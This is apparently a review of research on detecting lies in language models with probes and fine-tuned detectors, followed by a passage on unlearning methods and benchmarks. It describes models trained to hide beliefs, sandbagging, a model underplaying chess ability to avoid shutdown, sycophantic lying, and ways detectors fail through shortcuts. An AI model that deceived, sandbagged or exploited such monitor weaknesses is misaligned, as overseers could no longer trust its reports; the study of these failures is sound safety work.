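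They then added characters who know something and deny it. The new direction did better on the full dataset, but mainly because it responded to the words of a denial. On the identical replies, none of their three main role-play directions did better than random directions in the Llama and Qwen models. The directions barely reached the edge of the random range in Gemma, and one of the three did better in Mistral.

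Al Zami and colleagues derived a different direction from identical replies. They put the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The direction separated lies from honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not at all in the fourth. However, a simple text classifier could also tell the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question rather than the model's knowledge.

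### Honesty and obedience

Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to tell the truth, and in most conversations a model can do both. So a lie probe could learn to detect obedience instead of truthfulness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated them by pairing questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

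They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses from three models. In the simplest version of this test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting which system prompt was in use. To prevent this, they placed both answers after the same character's prompt, where only the false answer fits the instructions. The table gives results for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC here treats true answers as the positives.

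| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

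The first row is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The first four probes look about equally good when the prompts differ, but when the prompt is the same, two of them fall below chance while the other two still do well. All four fail the obedience test badly.

The last row is a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include yes-or-no questions for which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The obedient answer to these questions is always false, so the probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its results with the characters are better evidence because the training data contained no characters. It never scored below 0.900 in any of the three models.

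There are probably more shortcuts. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for probable text and one for a character's beliefs. But when the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. None of the known shortcuts explains this failure.

### Models trained to lie

Instructing a model to lie is convenient for experiments, but a monitor would have to catch lies that nobody asked for. Researchers imitate these with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. These models are hard to label because their false statements may not be lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but not if it now believes that the sky is green or has only learned to give the reply automatically.

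Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide, so the team trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The training data included written reasoning in which the model thinks about its secret before denying it. One model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately gets English maths questions wrong.

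They tested the beliefs on tasks where a belief could affect the answer but wasn't mentioned. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, and the model has to choose between masculine and feminine word endings. On tasks like this, the models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief about gender in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Even a fully consistent model would score below 100%, because the tasks don't strictly require the belief.

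To test prompted lies for comparison, Cooney and colleagues gave 31 models trivia questions with varied instructions to lie or be honest. More capable models were generally easier to monitor here. The detectors did much worse on the trained lies. The table gives median scores for the same Qwen models before and after the training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

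| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first two detectors have the same AUROC on the trained lies but quite different balanced accuracy. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still tends to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separates the two.

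The drop could come from the training or from the unfamiliar kind of lie. To test this, the team told a Qwen model without this training to keep the user's gender secret. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed at chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained models.

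A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it because the team kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model is lying requires a way to detect its real belief, so the test can include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect. All 13 models also come from two closely related Qwen models, so the results don't show how the detectors would do on lies trained into other families.

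### The Aletheia competition

In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, nineteen teams entered detectors for Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions trained to lie in different styles. Teams could check their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, whose contents the organisers kept secret. EleutherAI, one of the teams, published the AUROC of the organisers' baseline detectors.

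| Baseline detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up question probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Language model that reads the conversation | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

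A team that tested only Qwen on Iris would have found that all three probes work. The same types of probe did no better than guessing on Nemotron with Iris, and almost all of them did poorly on Notus. The language model that read the conversation did well on all three model families in Iris but not in Notus, so for this detector, testing on a second dataset was much more informative than testing a second or third model.

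EleutherAI's own probes had similar problems. Its team trained more than ten, and they often did well on the development data but fell towards chance on the leaderboard. After the competition, the team tested the five probes it still had on a broad set of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, by more than chance could explain. The team's final entry used one probe, and only for conversations in which the model had used tools and made no claims that could be checked. Averaging many probes wouldn't necessarily have helped, because probes that rank responses backwards cancel out probes that rank them correctly.

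Detectors that read only the text also use shortcuts. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired them all with the same reply apologising for not knowing. Language models that read these conversations still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical. They appear to have relied on whether they could answer the questions themselves, since models trained on similar text tend to be able to answer the same questions. This shortcut would fail for a secret that only one model has learned.

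### When a detector learns which model is speaking

Another shortcut appears when the lies and the honest text come from different models. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The paper's detector works on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, so it needs no access to the suspect model's activations. It caught 89% of the deceptive examples when the test mixed text from several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model.

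The detector had learned to recognise each model's style. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving it honest text from two models, which it told apart with high accuracy. Another method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently in different contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms, so the deception was detectable.

An activation probe is less prone to this mistake because it normally works with only one model. But if the lies came from a model trained to lie and the honest answers came from the original version, the probe might detect the extra training instead of the lying. Cooney and colleagues avoided this by asking each trained model about secrets it had and secrets it didn't have. For example, the model that hid the user's gender also had to say whether it knew the user's age. As a general remedy, Lin and colleagues recommend comparing lies and honest answers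 from the same model, and checking that the detector finds no difference between two sets of honest answers.

### Failures that may come from the labels

Sometimes a detector gets a poor score because the test is wrong. The clearest case is another Liars' Bench dataset, harm-pressure choice, in which a model picks an answer to a WMDP question in a harmful context. If the model chooses wrongly there but correctly elsewhere, the benchmark counts the wrong choice as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the WMDP questions and found that roughly a third may have faulty answers, most often because the answer key is incorrect. The checking model can make mistakes, but they found a similar error rate in a sample they checked themselves.

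They then ran the checking model on Llama's responses in the dataset. Its verdicts differed from the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If all of those responses are mislabeled, and each supposed lie is paired with each supposedly honest answer, both labels are right in 57% of pairs and exactly one is wrong in 38%. A perfect detector would rank the first group correctly and do no better than chance on the second, for an AUROC of about 0.77. A probe that scored 0.75 on this dataset might therefore be nearly perfect.

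Other results fit this estimate. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset they used, it scored 0.94 to 1.00 on three of them but only 0.75 to 0.82 on harm-pressure choice. They used a Mistral model, so the share of wrong labels may differ. Wrong labels can't fully explain the low scores, however, because at the deeper of their two layers, all the probes trained on other data scored below 0.5 on harm-pressure choice.

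Random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can make a good detector look weak but can't produce a score far below 0.5. The score of 0.12 on the knowledge-report dataset therefore needs another explanation, even though that dataset also uses WMDP questions. Labelling errors are also unlikely to explain the probes' failure on Notus, since a text-based method from EleutherAI scored 0.86 to 0.92 there.

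Disagreements about what counts as a lie cause a different labelling problem. EleutherAI objects to an example from Liars' Bench in which a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark's definition makes this a lie, but the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Similarly, von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says by default and users see the same false content whatever the reason. A probe that detects the intention to deceive would do badly on both examples, but a developer might still prefer it to one that flags every piece of fiction.

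Model organisms without verified beliefs leave the most room for doubt, because their labels may all be wrong in the same way. Many of them are built from Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Before being trained as a model organism, it falsely confessed to secret behaviours in response to 17.5 to 20% of the questions that Cooney and colleagues asked about them, while two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. If a probe finds no lie in one of these model organisms, the probe may have missed it, or the model may have had no hidden belief to find. Anthropic found that a detector can also fail on lies that models without this training tell under pressure. Its AUROC on these lies fell from 0.95 for familiar types to between 0.70 and 0.75 for new ones.

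## Whether more varied training data makes detectors general

Training a detector on more kinds of text is the obvious remedy for shortcuts. In the example with the word "not", two extra statements were enough to correct the probe because they broke the link between "not" and falsehood. Real datasets contain shortcuts that nobody has identified, so researchers combine many datasets and hope that each shortcut fails in at least some of them. Results range from encouraging to poor, partly because the experiments tested different things.

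### From one dataset to 41

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, such as answering general-knowledge questions and summarising news. Each dataset contained correct and incorrect text. The incorrect text was mostly wrong options from multiple-choice questions or convincing false answers written by a language model. They trained linear probes to distinguish correct from incorrect text using the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters.

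They began with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a common choice in earlier work. It was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave the right judgment 63% of the time, both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets.

Next they trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets stayed the same, and all came from the other three kinds of task. Logistic regression now reached 69% and the difference of means 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model.

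The difference-of-means probe's advantage over asking the model directly varied between models. In a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the probe reached 77% and asking reached 59%. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the figures were 74% and 73%.

### New examples and new domains

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a probe improves when its training data resembles the test data. Logistic regression averaged 69% when trained without any datasets from the same kind of task as the test dataset. It averaged 71% when they added the other datasets from that kind of task, and 79% when they also added examples from the test dataset itself. Most of the gain came from this last step, even though the test examples were never used in training.

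In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false claim: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes barely beat chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROC scores of about 0.55.

The first kind was sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to a science question because a supposed expert prefers another. Ying and colleagues paired these lies with cases in which the expert preferred the answer the model already believed. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting agreement. The second kind was expectation-inverted lying, their term for cases in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers count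 a true statement as the lie in these cases because it isn't what the user expects.

They then trained one probe on all the domains, including both kinds of lie and three existing deception tests. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They concluded that the model contains directions that separate honest from dishonest text in every domain, but that training on one domain fails to find them.

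The test examples were new, but every domain had been in the training data, which makes the result weaker evidence of generality than success on a new domain. Suppose a model represents falsehood separately in each domain. Its activations have four entries, each of which is 1 for false statements in one domain (geography, chemistry, sport or law) and 0 otherwise. A difference-of-means probe trained on all four domains points along (1, 1, 1, 1) and has an AUROC of 1 in each, so it looks like a general truth probe. Without law in the training data, the direction becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), every statement about law scores 0, and the AUROC for law is 0.5.

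Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They added truth directions to a smaller Llama model's activations while it processed factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, whereas the general direction slightly weakened it. One explanation they suggest is that a general direction is a sum of domain-specific ones and that the model uses only the specific ones. Such a sum would still help detect the kinds of lies it was trained on, but it might miss a new kind.

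Another difficulty is that a probe could succeed on both the ordinary and the expectation-inverted data by detecting whether the model did as it was told. The ordinary claims follow the request "Please tell me a fact", so a true statement obeys the user, whereas in the expectation-inverted data the model is instructed to be dishonest, so a false statement does. Lie probes are known to learn obedience. Adding varied data can therefore introduce a new shortcut as well as remove an old one.

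### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Azizian and colleagues had found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was a fairly weak guide to whether one would work on the other's task. Ying and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the cosine, which treats every dimension alike. Their activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

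$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

For example, take two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, which suggests that they give nearly opposite scores. But suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted similarity is then (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the second entry, where the probes have opposite signs, varies much less than the first.

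Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The high figure is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, a probe whose scores closely follow B's must also rank them well.

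However, a developer can't use the measure to anticipate problems with an unfamiliar type of lie. Calculating it requires a probe for the new domain, and training that probe requires labelled examples of those lies.

How well a probe transfers can also change when developers train the model further. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of claim, all but the ethical judgements, reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. The same drop appeared in two Qwen models, but only with stronger regularisation. A probe training set that covers a base model's falsehoods tolerably well may therefore need additions for the chat version.

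### Lies of a type left out of training

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used a stricter test with 12 situations in which open models lie without having been trained to. In one, the system prompt tells a chess program that it will be shut down permanently if its rating goes too high, and the model then picks a bad move and defends it. The researchers usually established what the model believed by asking it the same question without the pressure.

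They used the language model itself as the detector, fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied in it. Half of the lie types were used for training and the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On new types, the scores of 0.70 to 0.75 mentioned earlier were barely better than those of a model without fine-tuning. Training on several types together transferred no better than training on one. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap between the training types and new ones.

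The detectors that did transfer did so between similar situations. Training on one form of sycophancy helped with other forms. One detector was trained on cases where a model denied that it could handle pictures made of text characters. It also worked on the chess lies, since both involve a model understating its ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues give several possible reasons, some of which are not flaws in the detector. In one situation, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. It then chooses a wrong starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. The researchers count this as a lie about its reasoning, but the model may have no access to the reason for its choice. If so, training could not teach it to report that reason. The labels are also uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed them with the full background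 information, about a quarter changed, and 46% changed for one form of sycophancy.

Probes, another kind of detector, also generalized poorly when trained on more varied data. Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the usual training data for linear and more complex probes. On four datasets from Liars' Bench, each type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on. Adding three more categories of lie was therefore not enough to make the probes general, though these averages don't show whether it helped at all.

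### Variety and volume

Adding datasets usually also adds examples, so an improvement could come from the variety of the data or the number of examples. Liu and colleagues separated the two by cutting the training data from up to 800 examples per dataset to 10. The probes did about as well with the remaining 410 examples. A probe trained on one dataset had failed, so variety mattered more than the number of examples in this experiment.

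Liu and colleagues used more labelled data than the figure of ten examples suggests. Before training the final probe, they chose which attention heads to read by measuring how well each one did on 100 further examples from every training dataset. A team with only ten labelled examples of each kind couldn't have chosen the heads this way.

The largest experiment on this question points in the other direction. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, built a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. All the falsehoods can be recognised from the transcript or from common knowledge, so the labels are reliable. The team estimates that only 0.74% are wrong.

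In 19 of the families, the researchers took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" They paired both honest and deceptive first answers with both honest and deceptive replies to that question. A probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes", because it is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others.

They trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to small transformers with about 7 million parameters, and tested them on transcripts of AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Performance improved as the training set grew. On the largest Qwen model, AUROC rose by between 0.003 and 0.010 when the training set grew from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts. These gains are small, but the best score on that model was 0.987, which left little room for improvement. On another model, Kimi K3, one kind of probe gained 0.175. Its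 training settings had been chosen on the Qwen model and suited Kimi less well, which may explain part of that gain.

Training sets of every size covered the same 28 families, so the improvement can't come from adding new families. In sets of up to 39,000 transcripts, each family contributed the same number, while the full set drew more from the larger families. The improvement therefore mainly reflects the amount of data. In a separate experiment on variety, described in the paper's appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the number of transcripts and varied how many families they came from. They trained 640 probes on the Qwen model, using ten random orderings of the families.

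| Training transcripts | Effect of adding families |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | Too much variation between orderings to tell |
| 6,000 | Some gains, mostly over a single family and at most 0.049 |
| 15,000 | Average AUROC changed by at most 0.015 |
| 39,000 | Average AUROC changed by at most 0.005 |

In 16 of 108 comparisons between family counts, the 95% interval for the gain lay above zero. If variety had no effect, about three would do so by chance. Training on more families therefore probably helped, but only a little.

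The experiment is weak evidence against variety in general, for two reasons. First, no family had more than about 7,500 usable transcripts, so the team could compare one family with 28 only at the two smallest sizes. At 39,000 transcripts, they compared 14 families with 28. Second, most families share a design in which a question about honesty follows a conversation, and the agent test also ended with such a question. A probe may therefore have learned most of what it needed for this test from a single family, and the other 27 may have added less variety than 27 distinct designs would have.

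Liu and colleagues' finding that 10 examples were enough may also depend on the type of probe. They attribute it to the simplicity of linear probes, which need little data. On the Qwen model, linear probes gained the least from the last increase in data and small transformers gained the most. The pattern was less consistent on the other two models.

### Falsehoods that leave no trace in the text

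Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether their probes could detect falsehoods that nobody can recognise from the transcript. This transfer is demanding because a reader could identify almost all the falsehoods in the training data. In one test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. Every kind of probe achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

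In another test, eight versions of a Qwen model denied having a particular hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues had trained seven of them to hide something, and their own probes had done poorly on such models. The small-transformer probes had AUROC scores of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight versions, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two versions that hid a belief about the user's gender.

The detectors scored only 0.63 on a version of the model trained to get maths questions wrong deliberately, but 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model often doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

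These results show that a detector trained on visible falsehoods can work on hidden ones, but they do not show that the size or variety of the training set was responsible. The team varied the training data only in the agent test. They also used more complex probes than Cooney and colleagues had and added a question about truthfulness to each conversation. That question alone may account for much of the improvement. On the models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the small transformers, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

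### Several targeted probes

If one detector can't cover every kind of lie, a developer could train several. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes that contrast honest and dishonest instructions. They kept the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues but rewrote the pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

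On ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, the original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset instead gave an average of 0.797. The largest improvement was on lies told under pressure about well-known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The average of 0.797 is biased upward because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing its score. They checked this by choosing a probe on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in eight. Knowing the kind of deception beforehand therefore helps, but the category names don't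 reliably predict which probe will do best.

The 16 targeted probes probably detect far fewer than 16 distinct signals. The scores of six of them, including the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were strongly correlated with one another.

In the same study, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for 2.5%. The shares were similar on Llama 3.3 70B. Training this type of probe on more topics would therefore improve it little.

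Pooling the varied instructions into one probe doesn't seem to work as well. Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on the data from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on prompted lies by 31 models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. Scores rose on some models but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on one Qwen model. This result doesn't test the separate probes that Natarajan and colleagues recommend.

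Using many separate probes increases false positives. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 15%. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but correlated probes also add less coverage. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining targeted probes but did not test a combination. A developer who uses only one or two probes has to decide in advance which lies to look for.

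### Why the results differ

| Study | Detector | Main model | What the labels mean | What the main test held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Linear probe | Llama 2 7B chat | Text is correct or incorrect | Three kinds of task |
| Ying and colleagues | Linear probe trained on all domains | Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly true or false claims, plus several kinds of lie | New examples from the same domains |
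| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | Gemma 3 27B | Model contradicts its own belief, as judged by GPT-5 | Half of the lie types |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Linear and more complex probes | Qwen 3.5 397B | Model states a falsehood that the transcript or common knowledge reveals | Agent tasks and hidden falsehoods |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Separate linear probes | Gemma 2 9B | Instruction is honest or dishonest | Ten deception datasets |

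Some of the disagreement is about wording. Liu and colleagues describe an accuracy of 70% on new tasks as a hopeful sign, while Hopkins and colleagues describe an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 on new lie types as a failure. These results are close, because an accuracy of 70% at the best threshold corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 if a detector's scores for the two classes it separates follow bell curves of equal width. Liu and colleagues compared their result with the 54% accuracy of a probe trained on one dataset, while Hopkins and colleagues compared theirs with the AUROC of 0.95 they got on familiar lies.

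Labels probably explain part of the remaining difference. It is usually clear whether a statement contradicts an earlier part of the conversation, but much less clear whether a model that changed its answer under pressure was lying. A detector can't learn a general concept of lying from labels that mix lies with confusion. Collecting only clear cases doesn't solve the problem, because the unclear ones include many of the lies that safety researchers most want to catch.

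The type of detector is a less convincing explanation. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, which transferred worse than a probe when trained on one kind of task but better, at 78% against 70%, when trained on all 14. Fine-tuning may need more variety than Hopkins and colleagues' handful of lie types provided, but nobody has tested this with their labels.

The number of datasets is also a poor measure of variety. Forty-one datasets of correct and incorrect text contain no sycophantic lies, and 28 families built around similar questions may all allow the same shortcut. It matters more whether the added data include cases where the detector's current shortcut gives the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available while assuming that some new kind of lie may still escape detection. To estimate that risk, a developer can leave one type of lie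 out of training, test on it, and repeat for each type. The estimate will still be too optimistic if real lies resemble none of those types.

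## Unlearning beyond its original benchmark

Unlike probing, unlearning changes the model, so researchers usually test the result with two sets of questions. The forget set covers what the model should no longer know, and the retain set covers what it should still know. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would do well on the forget set but badly on the retain set.

The definition of success on the forget set depends on the purpose of unlearning. If someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with one retrained on everything except the forget set. If the purpose is to stop a model from helping to make weapons, they instead want it to do no better than guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign,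 because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it still has some information about them.

### Three unlearning losses

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set $D_F$, and researchers often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set $D_R$. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, the combined method minimises

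$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

The first term lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, and the second keeps the probability of the others high. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting but then damaged the model so badly that it produced gibberish.

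Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its original version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. It pushes each answer's probability down as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the push by a weight:

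$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer's probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value, the weight is only 0.2, so training does little to lower it further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would still be 0.89, and NPO would behave much like gradient ascent. NPO can use the same retain term.

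RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. Leaving out the average over tokens, its loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation there, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, which leaves later layers with little to work with. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Nothing in the first term distinguishes a request for dangerous knowledge from a harmless question that happens to use the same words.

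### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter books. They decided against plain gradient ascent because most of the words in a novel have little to do with its plot. For example, penalising the last word of "Hello. My name is Harry" could damage the model's understanding of "my name is".

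Instead, they trained the model to continue the books as though it had never read them. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and phrases from the books and suggested generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then trained the model to make the same predictions for the original text as it had made for the altered text. To remove remaining traces, they trained another copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of any tokens that this extra training had made more likely. The unlearning step took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training.

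Eldan and Russinovich measured the result with a score called Familiarity. The model continued 300 prompts about the books, and GPT-4 judged whether the continuations revealed any knowledge that was not in the prompts. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by only a point or two in most cases. They also tried the method on a small Microsoft model and described the results as similar, but published only those for Llama. They warned that the books' distinctive vocabulary might have made the task easier and that non-fiction could be harder to unlearn. They released the model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge.

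In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight kinds of test on an unlearned model. Its Familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's. The score stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although the original model also did poorly in those languages. Adversarial prompts and background information about the books it was meant to forget each raised the score somewhat. They also found that further training can bring back supposedly removed knowledge, as *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also reports.

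On the trivia questions, by contrast, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when it had to write short answers, and only a little worse when it had to choose between two answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that Familiarity suits this method too well. A model gets a high Familiarity score by producing words from the books, which the training discouraged, whereas a two-choice question requires only the letter A or B.

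The last three tests had mixed results. Probes could pick out the right answer to easy questions as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but not to the unlearned model's level, so the training achieved more than the instruction did. The training also damaged some related knowledge, as Familiarity fell in four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the films.

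The finding about languages is less certain than the others. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which questions in Russian easily produced facts about Harry Potter. These examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an average over translated prompts can hide successful extractions.

### TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

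Three benchmarks have since become standard.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Models supplied | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each | Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 | Facts learned in pretraining, harmful behaviour |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, in 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Zephyr 7B | Written answers, comparison with a retrained model |
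| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books | Llama 2 7B for news, ICLM 7B for books | The same text in more than one model |

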